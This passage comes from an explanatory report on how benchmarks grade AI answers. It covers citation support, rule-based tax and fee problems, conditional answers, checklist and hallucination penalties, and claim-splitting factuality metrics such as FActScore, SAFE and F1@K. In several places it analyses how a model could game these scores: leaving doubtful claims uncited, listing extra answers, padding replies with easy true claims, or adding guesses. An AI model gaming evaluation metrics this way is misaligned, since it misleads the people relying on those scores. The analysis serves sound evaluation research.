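Newer studies use variations of these measures. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives half credit for partial support. If the sentence about free entry received half a point and the uncited sentence none, recall would be 3.5 / 5 = 70%. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports both the share of all claims that are supported, which is 60% here, and the share of cited claims that are supported, which is 3 / 4 = 75%. A model could raise the second figure by leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

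Checking that a source exists and supports the answer doesn't show whether the answer is true, since the source itself may be wrong, for example about an opening year. In law, a real case can support a claim but no longer be valid.

### How often sources support the claims

Rao and colleagues recount early results in which even the best models tested on ALCE lacked complete citation support about half the time. They also cite a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences produced by AI search engines.

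Jeong's 2026 study checked whether medical citations existed and whether they supported the claims they were cited for. Among 4,649 citations that existed, an AI grader judged that 15.9% did not support the claim, while a grader from another company judged that 10.6% did not. Invented sources were rare, at 0.7%, so checking only whether a source existed would have missed most of the bad citations.

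The graders normally read only the title and abstract of each paper, so they could have missed support in the main text. But in a sample of 149 citations, a grader that read the full text found a similar rate, 16.1%. A more serious weakness is that no medical experts have checked the verdicts. People without medical training checked a sample and found fewer bad citations than the AI graders did.

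Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested longer research reports. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports on questions from a set of 130. For each pair of a sentence and a link, the researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. An AI grader made the last two judgements. These are some of the results:

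| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of those pages passed the fact check. A reader who clicked the links only to see whether they looked right would be unlikely to notice this.

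These rates look far worse than Jeong's, but much of the difference may come from how the two studies treat partial support. Onweller and colleagues' grader could only pass or fail a sentence, and had to fail any whose facts were contradicted, missing from the page or uncertain. Jeong's grader had a middle category for partial support, so the 15.9% covers only citations with no support at all. Another 47% partly supported their claims, and 37% fully supported them. If partial support counted as a failure, 63% of the citations in Jeong's study would fail.

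Onweller and colleagues' way of matching sentences to links may also lower the scores. When a link comes at the end of a passage, their program applies it to all the sentences before it that have no link of their own. If a model writes five sentences and adds a link meant only for the last one, the program checks all five against that page, and four could fail even though the link supports the fifth.

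Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many times two models could use their tools per report, from 2 to 150. Surprisingly, as the limit rose, the share of facts that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer searches may also have led to longer passages with fewer links per sentence, which would lower the scores under the study's matching rule.

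### Citations to news articles

The best-known test of news citations, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), is now out of date. Researchers from Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries across the eight tools. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

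Nolan (2025) reported in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that AI search tools were wrong more than 60% of the time. The tools seldom indicated that they couldn't find an article. Some gave made-up links, and others cited copies of articles on other websites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer chatbots on news, but neither repeated the Tow Center's test. In a February trial described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the best of six chatbots correctly answered 95.6% of multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. This score doesn't measure citation accuracy, because a chatbot can choose the right option without linking to the right article.

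Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure combines three problems, so it can't be compared with the Tow Center's 60%. Repeating the excerpt test on current models would show whether chatbots have become better at identifying and linking to news articles.

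## How is an answer graded when it depends on a rule or an assumption?

A true statement with a sound source can still be the wrong answer for the person who asked. The £20,000 limit is correct, but if the saver also puts £15,000 into a stocks and shares ISA, she can pay only £5,000 into her cash ISA. The right answer for her depends on her circumstances, the rule that all her ISAs share one allowance, the version of that rule in force for the tax year she means, and the country whose rules apply to her.

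If *s* is the amount she puts into other ISAs, her limit for the cash ISA is £20,000 − *s*. Under the plan that the government dropped in October, it would have been the smaller of £12,000 and £20,000 − *s*. If *s* is £15,000, both limits are £5,000, so a chatbot that relied on the abandoned plan would still give her the right figure. The limits differ only if she puts less than £8,000 into other ISAs. To test whether a model uses the current rule, a tester has to choose facts for which the abandoned plan gives a different answer.

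### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented rule | Borrowers can stop repaying a British student loan once they move abroad |
| Outdated rule | The saver can pay at most £12,000 into a cash ISA |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A British traveller gets the rules of American insurers |
| Omitted condition | "You can pay in £20,000", with no mention of the shared allowance |
| Right rule, wrongly applied | "Your ISAs share £20,000, so after £15,000 you have £10,000 left" |
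| User's false assumption accepted | Advice on how to invest an ISA allowance of £25,000 |

Comparing a reply with a reference figure catches only some of these errors. The reply that omits the condition would pass because it gives the official limit, and the advice about £25,000 may contain no figure to compare.

Chatbots often omit conditions when a rule differs within one country. For a benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which produced about 1,540 replies per chatbot. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which gave the first results in October 2026, reported that several models presented rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied across the UK. Such an answer is correct for a reader in that nation, so a grader can catch the error only if the reference answer covers all four.

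Full Fact's staff marked replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated policies or figures as current. Full Fact asked the questions daily and found that some chatbots changed their answers, which a single run can't show. The Open Data Institute (ODI) also found very high variance and a "long tail" of unreliable answers in its benchmark on British government services.

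Users don't always say where they live. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, a podcast from the consumer group Which?, Rowe discusses a test of five chatbots on 15 money questions. When asking about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, the tester deliberately left out that he was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years.

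It is debatable whether those replies were false, since the question didn't rule out the United States. But a British traveller who followed them might fail to declare an illness. A chatbot could avoid this by stating which country it has assumed, or by asking. When the tester asked how much he could borrow for a mortgage, most of the chatbots did ask about his income and savings. In the marking scheme, accuracy was one of five criteria worth 20 points each, so a reply based on the wrong country's rules could in principle still score 80 out of 100.

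Sometimes the user's question contains the mistake. In September 2025, Which? asked AI tools, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?", although the limit was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and the last two also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. A reply could miss the error and still contain only sensible investment ideas, so the marking scheme has to require the correction explicitly. A single question from 2025 is weak evidence of how often current chatbots accept such assumptions.

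The same test shows how omitting a condition can make an answer false. Three of the tools did not mention that a code on guaranteed speeds is voluntary for broadband companies. Two of them said that customers with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty, which is true only if their company has signed the code.

### Answers that a program can calculate

Grading is simplest when a program can work out the answer from the rules. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) contains 95 real rules on American Airlines' baggage fees, American income tax and transactions involving NBA basketball players. Each of its 816 problems comes with the rules, so models don't have to remember them. A model has to pick out the relevant rules and apply them to facts such as the number and weight of a passenger's bags.

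Zhou and colleagues checked the final answer and also measured two earlier steps. **Recall** is the share of the relevant rules that the model used. **Application correctness** is the share of those used rules that it applied correctly. If a baggage fee depends on five rules, and a model uses four of them and applies three of those correctly, its recall is 4/5 = 80% and its application correctness is 3/4 = 75%. Its final figure is probably wrong.

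These are some of the results on the easiest level:

| Task and model | Recall | Application correctness | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees, GPT-4o | 62% | 86% | 2% |
| Baggage fees, o1-preview | 89% | 97% | 54% |
| Income tax, Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 83% | 1% |
| Income tax, Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.8% | 89% | 10% |

GPT-4o failed the baggage problems mostly because it overlooked rules, while Llama used nearly all the right rules on the tax problems but made mistakes in applying them. Grading only the final answers would hide this difference, because the two models look equally bad by that measure. Models showed a different weakness on the basketball problems, where they confused similar rules. Even on the easiest of these problems, about a quarter of the rules that o1-preview used were irrelevant.

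Including one solved example in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the easiest baggage problems from 2% to 32%, so its low score was probably due in part to difficulty setting out the calculation. These models are all from 2024. GPT-4o also identified which rules each reply had used, so the breakdown depends on an automated grader.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could complete 51 fairly simple American tax returns for 2024. It gave them all the information needed except the tax rules, and compared the main lines of each return with the output of conventional tax software. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 81% of lines right, but only 32% of its returns were right on every line, because one early mistake carries through to later lines.

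When Bock and colleagues allowed an error of up to $5 on each line, Gemini's share of correct returns rose to 52%. Much of the difference came from a single rule. One taxpayer, a head of household, had a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates directly:

$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789.

The right answer is $2,792. The tax authority requires anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in a printed table, which gives the same figure for every income from $26,000 up to $26,050. The model used the right rates and did the arithmetic correctly, but its method was wrong. The lenient measure does not count this error, though an official return has to follow the table.

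Bock and colleagues also ran each test four times, because a taxpayer needs a reliable answer. If a model has an 80% chance of getting a return right on each independent attempt, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times (0.8 to the power of four). Scores fell as they required more successes in a row. They conclude that conventional tax software, which their employer Column Tax makes, is still necessary.

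*TaxLab*, a successor from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests newer models on 55 invented tax returns for 2025. An accountant checked each of the 3,142 rules behind the reference answers against its official source. The model gets official guidance, an empty return and only some of the taxpayer's details. It has to get the rest by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. A model that doesn't notice a missing detail may invent it.

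Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest share of perfect returns, 64.0%, where a perfect return is one with every field the accountant selected for checking correct. Claude Fable 5.1 leads on the other two measures, with the right final outcome on 81.8% of returns and 91.9% of checked fields correct. At most 64.0% of Fable 5.1's returns were perfect, so at least 17.8% had the right outcome despite a wrong field, because some mistakes cancel out or don't affect the tax due.

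The returns, the tools and the fields checked all differ between the 32% and 64% results, so the increase is not a clean measure of progress. Access to official guidance also raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points. DAPLab can trace each wrong field to the rules behind it, which shows, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs is 5.2 times the model's average.

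### Answers that hold only under conditions

A chatbot can't always ask for the missing facts, and in most tests it gets only one reply, so the best it can do is say how the answer depends on those facts. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov devised a way to grade such replies in *ConditionalQA* (2021). They took 652 documents from the UK government's website and had British residents write questions after seeing only a short extract. The residents didn't know which details would matter, so they often left some out, as real users do.

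In one example, Ann's husband has died and she wants to know whether she can get help with the funeral costs. According to the document, the answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but it may be "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work. A full answer gives both answers and their conditions.

Each answer's score is the match with the reference answer (1 or 0) multiplied by the F1 of its conditions:

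score = answer match × F1(conditions given, conditions required).

F1 works here as it did in the test on Dutch statistics, but with conditions in place of numbers. If an answer needs no conditions and the model gives none, F1 is 1. The total is the average over all the reference answers. Ann's question has two of these, so possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Calculation | Score |
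|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no", each with the right condition | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
| Only "yes", with the right condition | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Only "yes", with the right condition and an unnecessary one | (0.67 + 0) / 2 | 0.33 |
| Only "yes", with no condition | (0 + 0) / 2 | 0.00 |

A model could try to raise its score by listing many possible answers, so the formula penalizes replies that give more answers than the reference has. If a model gives *m* answers and the reference has *n*, with *m* greater than *n*, the formula multiplies the score by *e* to the power of (1 − *m*/*n*). A reply that added a third answer to the two correct ones would score 0.61.

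In SimpleQA Verified, by contrast, a reply that lists several possibilities without choosing one counts as not attempted. That rule suits a question with a single answer, but it would give Ann's chatbot no credit for the most useful reply.

Sun and colleagues also made pairs of questions by moving a condition into the user's description. If Ann says the funeral will be in the UK, the model should no longer give that as a condition. The pairs test whether a model uses what the user has told it or repeats every condition in the document.

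One weakness of the scoring is that the 2021 models got their best scores when they never gave any conditions, presumably because many questions didn't need any. Models also had to select conditions from the document's text, so grading a chatbot's free wording would need an extra step to match it to that text. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *KGCaRe* (2026).

### Requiring every element

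Financial advice usually needs more than a single fact and a single condition. In September 2026, the British company Saturn published a test of money questions in which a reply passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, which graders call an all-pass standard. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) is available in full only to people who give their contact details, but *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes the method and main results.

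Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, for a total of 10,890 replies. The 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time on average. They passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 61% overall and 33% on hard questions. Paid models averaged 51% and free ones 37%.

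Most of the remaining 57% of answers failed because they were incomplete, but many reports treated them all as wrong, including Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, 37.1% were incomplete in other ways, 6.1% contained an invented rule and 2.3% gave outdated guidance. If those shares apply to the same 17 models, about 32% of all replies failed because they were incomplete, 3.5% because they contained an invented rule and 1.3% because they were out of date. Randall gives no breakdown of the other failures, which come to about 21% of all replies.

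The rarer errors can be serious. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times*' report on the test, describes a pension answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have cost the user £17,500 in tax. The invented student loan rule in the table of errors also comes from this test. Models with less knowledge may be more likely to invent rules, as *TaxPraBen* (2026) found with Chinese tax questions.

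Saturn sells AI to more than 750 financial advice firms, so it benefits if ordinary chatbots look unreliable. It also wrote the standard that the replies had to meet. The figures may still be right, but an outsider would need the questions and marking lists to judge whether every required element was necessary.

An all-pass standard produces low scores even when replies are mostly complete. Suppose a good answer needs eight elements, and a model includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are present is

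0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%.

With 20 elements it falls to 12%. These figures are illustrative, not Saturn's data, although they happen to match its averages. To pass 90% of the time with eight elements, the model would need to include each one 98.7% of the time.

The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, which they rarely are. If a model either knows a subject or doesn't, some replies will tend to lack several elements at once. If all eight elements were always present or absent together, the pass rate would be 90%. If no reply lacked more than one element, it would be 20%. A pass rate therefore can't be converted into the share of elements present, so a reader needs both figures.

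### Partial credit and compulsory elements

The alternative to all-pass is to give credit for each element. Suppose a checklist for the saver's question has four elements: all her ISAs share one allowance, the allowance is £20,000, she can therefore pay £5,000 into a cash ISA, and the planned limit of £12,000 is not going ahead. Four marking schemes would treat three imperfect replies like this:

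| Reply | Partial credit | Partial credit, £5,000 compulsory | All-pass | All-pass, but a serious hallucination cancels the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the abandoned plan | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Gives £10,000 in place of £5,000 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has all four elements, but adds that she needs HMRC's permission | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Plain partial credit gives the first two replies the same mark, though only the second could lead her to break the rules. All-pass grading fails both. Making the £5,000 figure compulsory separates them but does not penalise the invented rule in the third reply.

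Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, last updated in September 2026, uses compulsory elements to grade research on American corporate tax. Tax professionals wrote a checklist for each question, with an average of 23.6 elements. Each element has a weight from 1 to 3, and about 40% are compulsory. Missing a compulsory element reduces the score for the question to zero. Otherwise the score is the weighted share of elements present, adjusted for citations:

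task score = checklist score × (0.7 + 0.3 × *q*),

where *q* is the share of cited sources that turn out to be real, authoritative documents. A reply with 80% of the points and half its citations in order would score 80% × 0.85 = 68%.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest average score, 77.64%, but it satisfied the whole checklist (the all-pass measure) on only 49.22% of questions. The two measures differ by 26 to 43 points for all 18 models. GPT-5.5 ranks above Gemini 3.7 Flash on the average but below it on the all-pass measure, because it more often misses a single element.

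A model's score can depend heavily on which elements are compulsory. One public question asks how New York and California treat a tax credit for business partners, including whether each state refunds any unused part. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those didn't explain how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one business. That element was compulsory, but the question doesn't mention such partners. A zero here therefore doesn't show that a model got the refund wrong, though tax professionals may have good reason to consider the missing element essential.

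Checklists can also favour long replies. The three highest-scoring models wrote 2,366 to 2,757 words on average, while GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest replies, averaging 956 words, and had the lowest all-pass rate. Long replies aren't necessary, since the experts' own answers satisfied every element in an average of 601 words. But adding material can improve a model's chances of including whatever the checklist requires, and a checklist of required elements doesn't penalise false additions.

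Vals AI's partial scores still separate models better than its older test, *TaxEval*, which is now archived. On *TaxEval*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.96% and Grok 3, a model from early 2025, scored 75.88%.

### When a hallucination cancels the mark

In law, a false claim in an answer may matter more than an omission, because a lawyer could repeat the claim in court. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real legal documents before answering. Some of the questions were about a particular place or date, and some had false premises.

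Magesh and colleagues graded correctness and citations separately. An answer is misgrounded if it cites a source for an important factual claim but the source doesn't support that claim. If the claim has no citation, the answer is ungrounded. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. By that definition, a chatbot that gave the saver the right limit but cited Tomlinson's column on the abandoned plan would be hallucinating. The same figure with no citation would be ungrounded but not a hallucination.

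The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. The tests date from 2024, and the tools have changed since. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on current versions, so these percentages may not match current error rates.

The legal AI company Harvey has since built a benchmark of complete legal tasks, such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover and writing a report for the deal team. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that the first version had more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria written by experts, or about 60 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from the project and adds a penalty for hallucinations.

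Here a hallucination is an error found by checking the work against the documents supplied for the task. It is material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and minor if it is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. Three language models grade whether the work meets every criterion. If two of the three pass it, the task earns two thirds of a mark, but a single material hallucination reduces that to zero. Minor hallucinations don't affect the score.

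These are some of the results from early December 2026:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

With partial credit, Muse Spark 1.3 would come first in this table. It comes fourth because its work contains far more material hallucinations. Astra for Law 6.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 5.8 points, but that is only seven tasks, so the lead is less secure than it looks.

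The top score of 20.8% is low mainly because the tasks have so many criteria. If a task has 60 criteria and a model meets each one 94.4% of the time independently, it will meet them all only about 3% of the time. Astra for Law 6.2 did much better than 3%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

The hallucination penalty's effect on the scores is harder to estimate, because the penalty changes the result only for work that at least one judge has passed on every criterion. The original version had no penalty, and its top score at launch was 14.2%, but Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two versions because the tasks, criteria and judges have changed.

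Harvey found in its studies that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer, which supports a heavy penalty. But the scheme gives zero both to a report with one material error and to a report with ten, although a lawyer could correct the first much faster. It also gives zero to an accurate report that misses one criterion out of 60. The number of hallucinations per task and the share of criteria met show these differences, so they are more useful than the final score to a lawyer who will check and correct the work.

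## How can a long answer be graded?

Most questions have no checklist of required elements. To grade a long answer without one, researchers usually break it into claims, each a single checkable statement, and look up every claim separately. Suppose a chatbot tells the saver:

> ISAs began in 1998. They have an annual limit of £20,000. If you put £15,000 into a stocks and shares ISA, you can pay only £5,000 into a cash ISA that year. They are a great way to start saving.

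Only the date is wrong, because ISAs began in April 1999.

### From paragraph to score

Most published methods grade such a paragraph in five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model splits the text into short statements, such as "They have an annual limit of £20,000".
2. **Restore missing context.** That statement doesn't show what "they" are, so a model rewrites it as "British ISAs have an annual limit of £20,000". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
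3. **Find evidence.** Software searches the web, or a fixed reference such as Wikipedia, for each claim.
4. **Judge each claim.** A model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** The simplest score is precision. If the evidence supports *S* claims out of *C*, precision is *S* / *C*.

The first two steps can decide the result, as two ways of splitting the same paragraph show:

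| Careless split | Verdict | Careful split | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAs began in 1998 | Contradicted | ISAs began in 1998 | Contradicted |
| ISAs have an annual limit of £20,000 | Supported | ISAs have an annual limit of £20,000 | Supported |
| A saver can pay only £5,000 into a cash ISA | Contradicted | A saver who puts £15,000 into a stocks and shares ISA can pay only £5,000 into a cash ISA that year | Supported |
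| ISAs are a great way to start saving | Undecided | Left out, as an opinion | None |

Precision is 25% (1/4) after the careless split and 67% (2/3) after the careful one. The careless split separated the £5,000 limit from its condition, which turned a true sentence into a false claim.

The same fault can hide an error. Suppose the chatbot had written, "Even if you put £15,000 into a stocks and shares ISA, you can still pay £20,000 into a cash ISA." That is false because the two accounts share one allowance. Without its condition, the claim becomes "You can pay £20,000 into a cash ISA", and a grader would probably find a page that supports it.

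### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) pioneered this approach with biographies. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, checks them against Wikipedia and reports precision, the share that Wikipedia supports. Biographies suit the method because nearly every sentence states a fact about one person. But *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that FActScore leaves pronouns unresolved. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't show whose credits they are.

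SAFE, a 2024 method from Jerry Wei and colleagues, extended the approach to other subjects. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague claims and discards irrelevant ones. But it kept FActScore's instructions for splitting text almost unchanged, so it still tries to turn everything into a claim. Song and colleagues found that it extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". It also split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims:

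- It is a place.
- It is a Napoleonic museum.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums.
- It is one of the best in the world.

If the house were not a museum at all, that one mistake would count as three errors.

In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and judged 39 of the extractions (68%) faulty. Some repeated each other, some were too vague to check ("The implications are significant"), and SAFE's relevance check had discarded a valid definition. A single answer can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that the list of claims can differ greatly from the text.

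Song and colleagues' VeriScore method extracts only checkable claims, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. The extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace a pronoun such as "they" with a name as it extracts each claim. Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). Their instructions were to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce, so the result doesn't show that its final scores are more accurate.

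Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims against Google search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. VeriScore puts contradicted and undecided claims into a single "unsupported" category. In this sample, 94% of the unsupported claims were undecided, so a precision of 55% would not mean that 45% of the claims were factual errors. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people had encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the era, and Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against the claim, even after a long search of their own.

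### Adding context back

In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) measured how much these choices matter. They scored the same set of biographies, written by 12 language models, and changed only the methods for splitting the text, adding context and judging the claims. The average score ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%.

Adding context changed individual verdicts in both directions. The grader rejected "She has appeared in several television series" until the claim named Susan Sarandon. It accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor", probably because Perry starred in *Friends*, but rejected the version that named the sitcom, *The Matt Payne Show*.

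The added context can also be wrong. The Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera did begin a wrestling career, but the rewritten claim also gave him another wrestler's name, and the grader rejected the whole statement. DnDScore therefore gives the grader both a short version of each claim and one with context, but asks for a verdict only on the short one. Compared with judging the short claims without context, this changed 17% of verdicts, nearly all from false to true, and raised the average score from 35.9% to 51.6%.

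A higher score may not be more accurate. In another printed example, the added context wrongly describes Prince Daniel of Sweden as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, his brother-in-law. A grader given the whole statement accepted it.

Extracted claims can also lose conditions that were in the original answer. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE's method had extracted from answers to real users' questions. They found that 12.7% were incomplete, and that about half of those, or roughly one in 15 of all the claims, had lost a condition. For example, SAFE extracted from an answer about gold the claim that the price could fall by 20% to 50% or more, but left out that this would happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared.

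Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A grader could confirm both the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Annotators in the VeriFact study found an average of 1.24 missing connections of cause or time per answer.

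VeriFact adds a repair step. Three language models check for incomplete claims and lost connections, and a model then rewrites or adds claims wherever any of the three has flagged a problem. Individually, the models agreed poorly with the human annotators, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but together they caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the lost connections. False alarms matter less, because rewriting an already complete claim usually does no harm.

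Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared methods on answers picked for having many such faults. On these answers, 56.7% of SAFE's claims were incomplete, compared with 22.5% of VeriFact's. VeriFact also covered more of the facts that human annotators had written out (87%, compared with 78% for SAFE). GPT-4o decided which claims were incomplete and was also one of VeriFact's three models, which could have favoured VeriFact. That probably made little difference, since only 26.3% of claims were incomplete when VeriFact ran without GPT-4o.

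When people completed the incomplete claims by hand, a quarter of the verdicts changed. Far fewer claims were supported and many more were contradicted, so the older methods had made the models look more accurate than they were. In the DnDScore study, by contrast, added context nearly always turned "false" into "true". The kind of missing context probably explains much of the difference. A grader can't confirm a claim about an unnamed "she", so adding the name helps. A claim that has lost its condition is often vaguer or more general than the original, and evidence that seems to support it may not support the full sentence.

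### Thin evidence and high costs

Many graders use only the short description that a search engine shows with each link, not the page itself. Wan and colleagues found that these descriptions averaged 24 words and often broke off mid-sentence. Their method, FaStFact, downloads the pages, which averaged 7,054 words, and gives the grader the most relevant passages.

Checking every claim is also expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 grading 400 of GPT-4o's answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 per answer, and later trained smaller open models to do the grading. FaStFact saves money by extracting claims from many sentences at once, which also reduces repetition. To save on searches, the model that extracts a claim first judges it from memory, and the software searches only if the model isn't confident enough. If the model is confident but wrong, the mistake goes unchecked.

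Wan and colleagues compared several methods on 400 answers that people had also marked, using the same language model for each method. The scores combine precision with the number of claims, and the average score from the human marks was 0.792. Tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, largely determine the cost.

| Method | Average score | Difference from human score | Tokens per answer |
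|---|---|---|---|
| FaStFact | 0.780 | −0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 | 22,848 |
| FActScore, adapted to search Google | 0.919 | +0.127 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 | 49,622 |

FaStFact's average score nearly matches the human average partly by luck, because its errors on the five sets of questions cancelled out. It scored biographies far too high, at 0.677 against a human score of 0.522, and open-ended questions and essays too low, at 0.774 against 0.889. The average absolute gap across the five sets is about 0.07, six times the gap in the table.

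The human annotators also seem to have corrected FaStFact's lists of claims rather than writing their own, since Wan and colleagues report how many claims the annotators removed, added, revised or left alone. Starting from one method's list would tend to favour that method. FaStFact's verdicts on whether a claim was supported, unsupported or irrelevant matched the annotators' 93% of the time, and 88% of the time on biographies.

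### F1@K and the reward for length

Precision alone favours short answers. A chatbot that tells the saver only that ISAs are British savings accounts gets 100%. SAFE therefore introduced a score called F1@K, which also requires a certain number of supported claims, *K*. With *S* supported claims out of *C*:

precision *P* = *S* / *C*

recall *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

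Suppose *K* is 64. An answer with 36 of its 40 claims supported has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 36/64 = 0.56, so it scores 0.69. An answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 10/64 = 0.16, so it scores 0.27. The shorter answer gets less than half the score of the longer one, even when it is better for the user because they needed only those 10 facts.

The choice of *K* can reverse the order of answers:

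| Answer | *K* = 10 | *K* = 21 | *K* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 15 of 20 claims supported | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 36 of 40 claims supported | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Adding ten claims, half of them wrong, to the 10-claim answer could produce the answer with 15 of 20 claims supported. At a *K* of 21 or 64, this raises the score despite the five added errors. As long as *S* is no greater than *K*, F1@K rewards guessing in the same way as the F1 score on SimpleQA Verified. An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the 10-claim answer at *K* = 64, that threshold is only 13.5%.

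Padding with easy claims works even better. If the chatbot adds 26 obvious truths to the 10-claim answer, such as "The United Kingdom has a tax authority", all 36 claims are supported and the answer scores 0.72. That beats the 40-claim answer, though the saver learns nothing useful from the added claims. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, more padding no longer improves recall, but it still raises precision if the answer contains errors.

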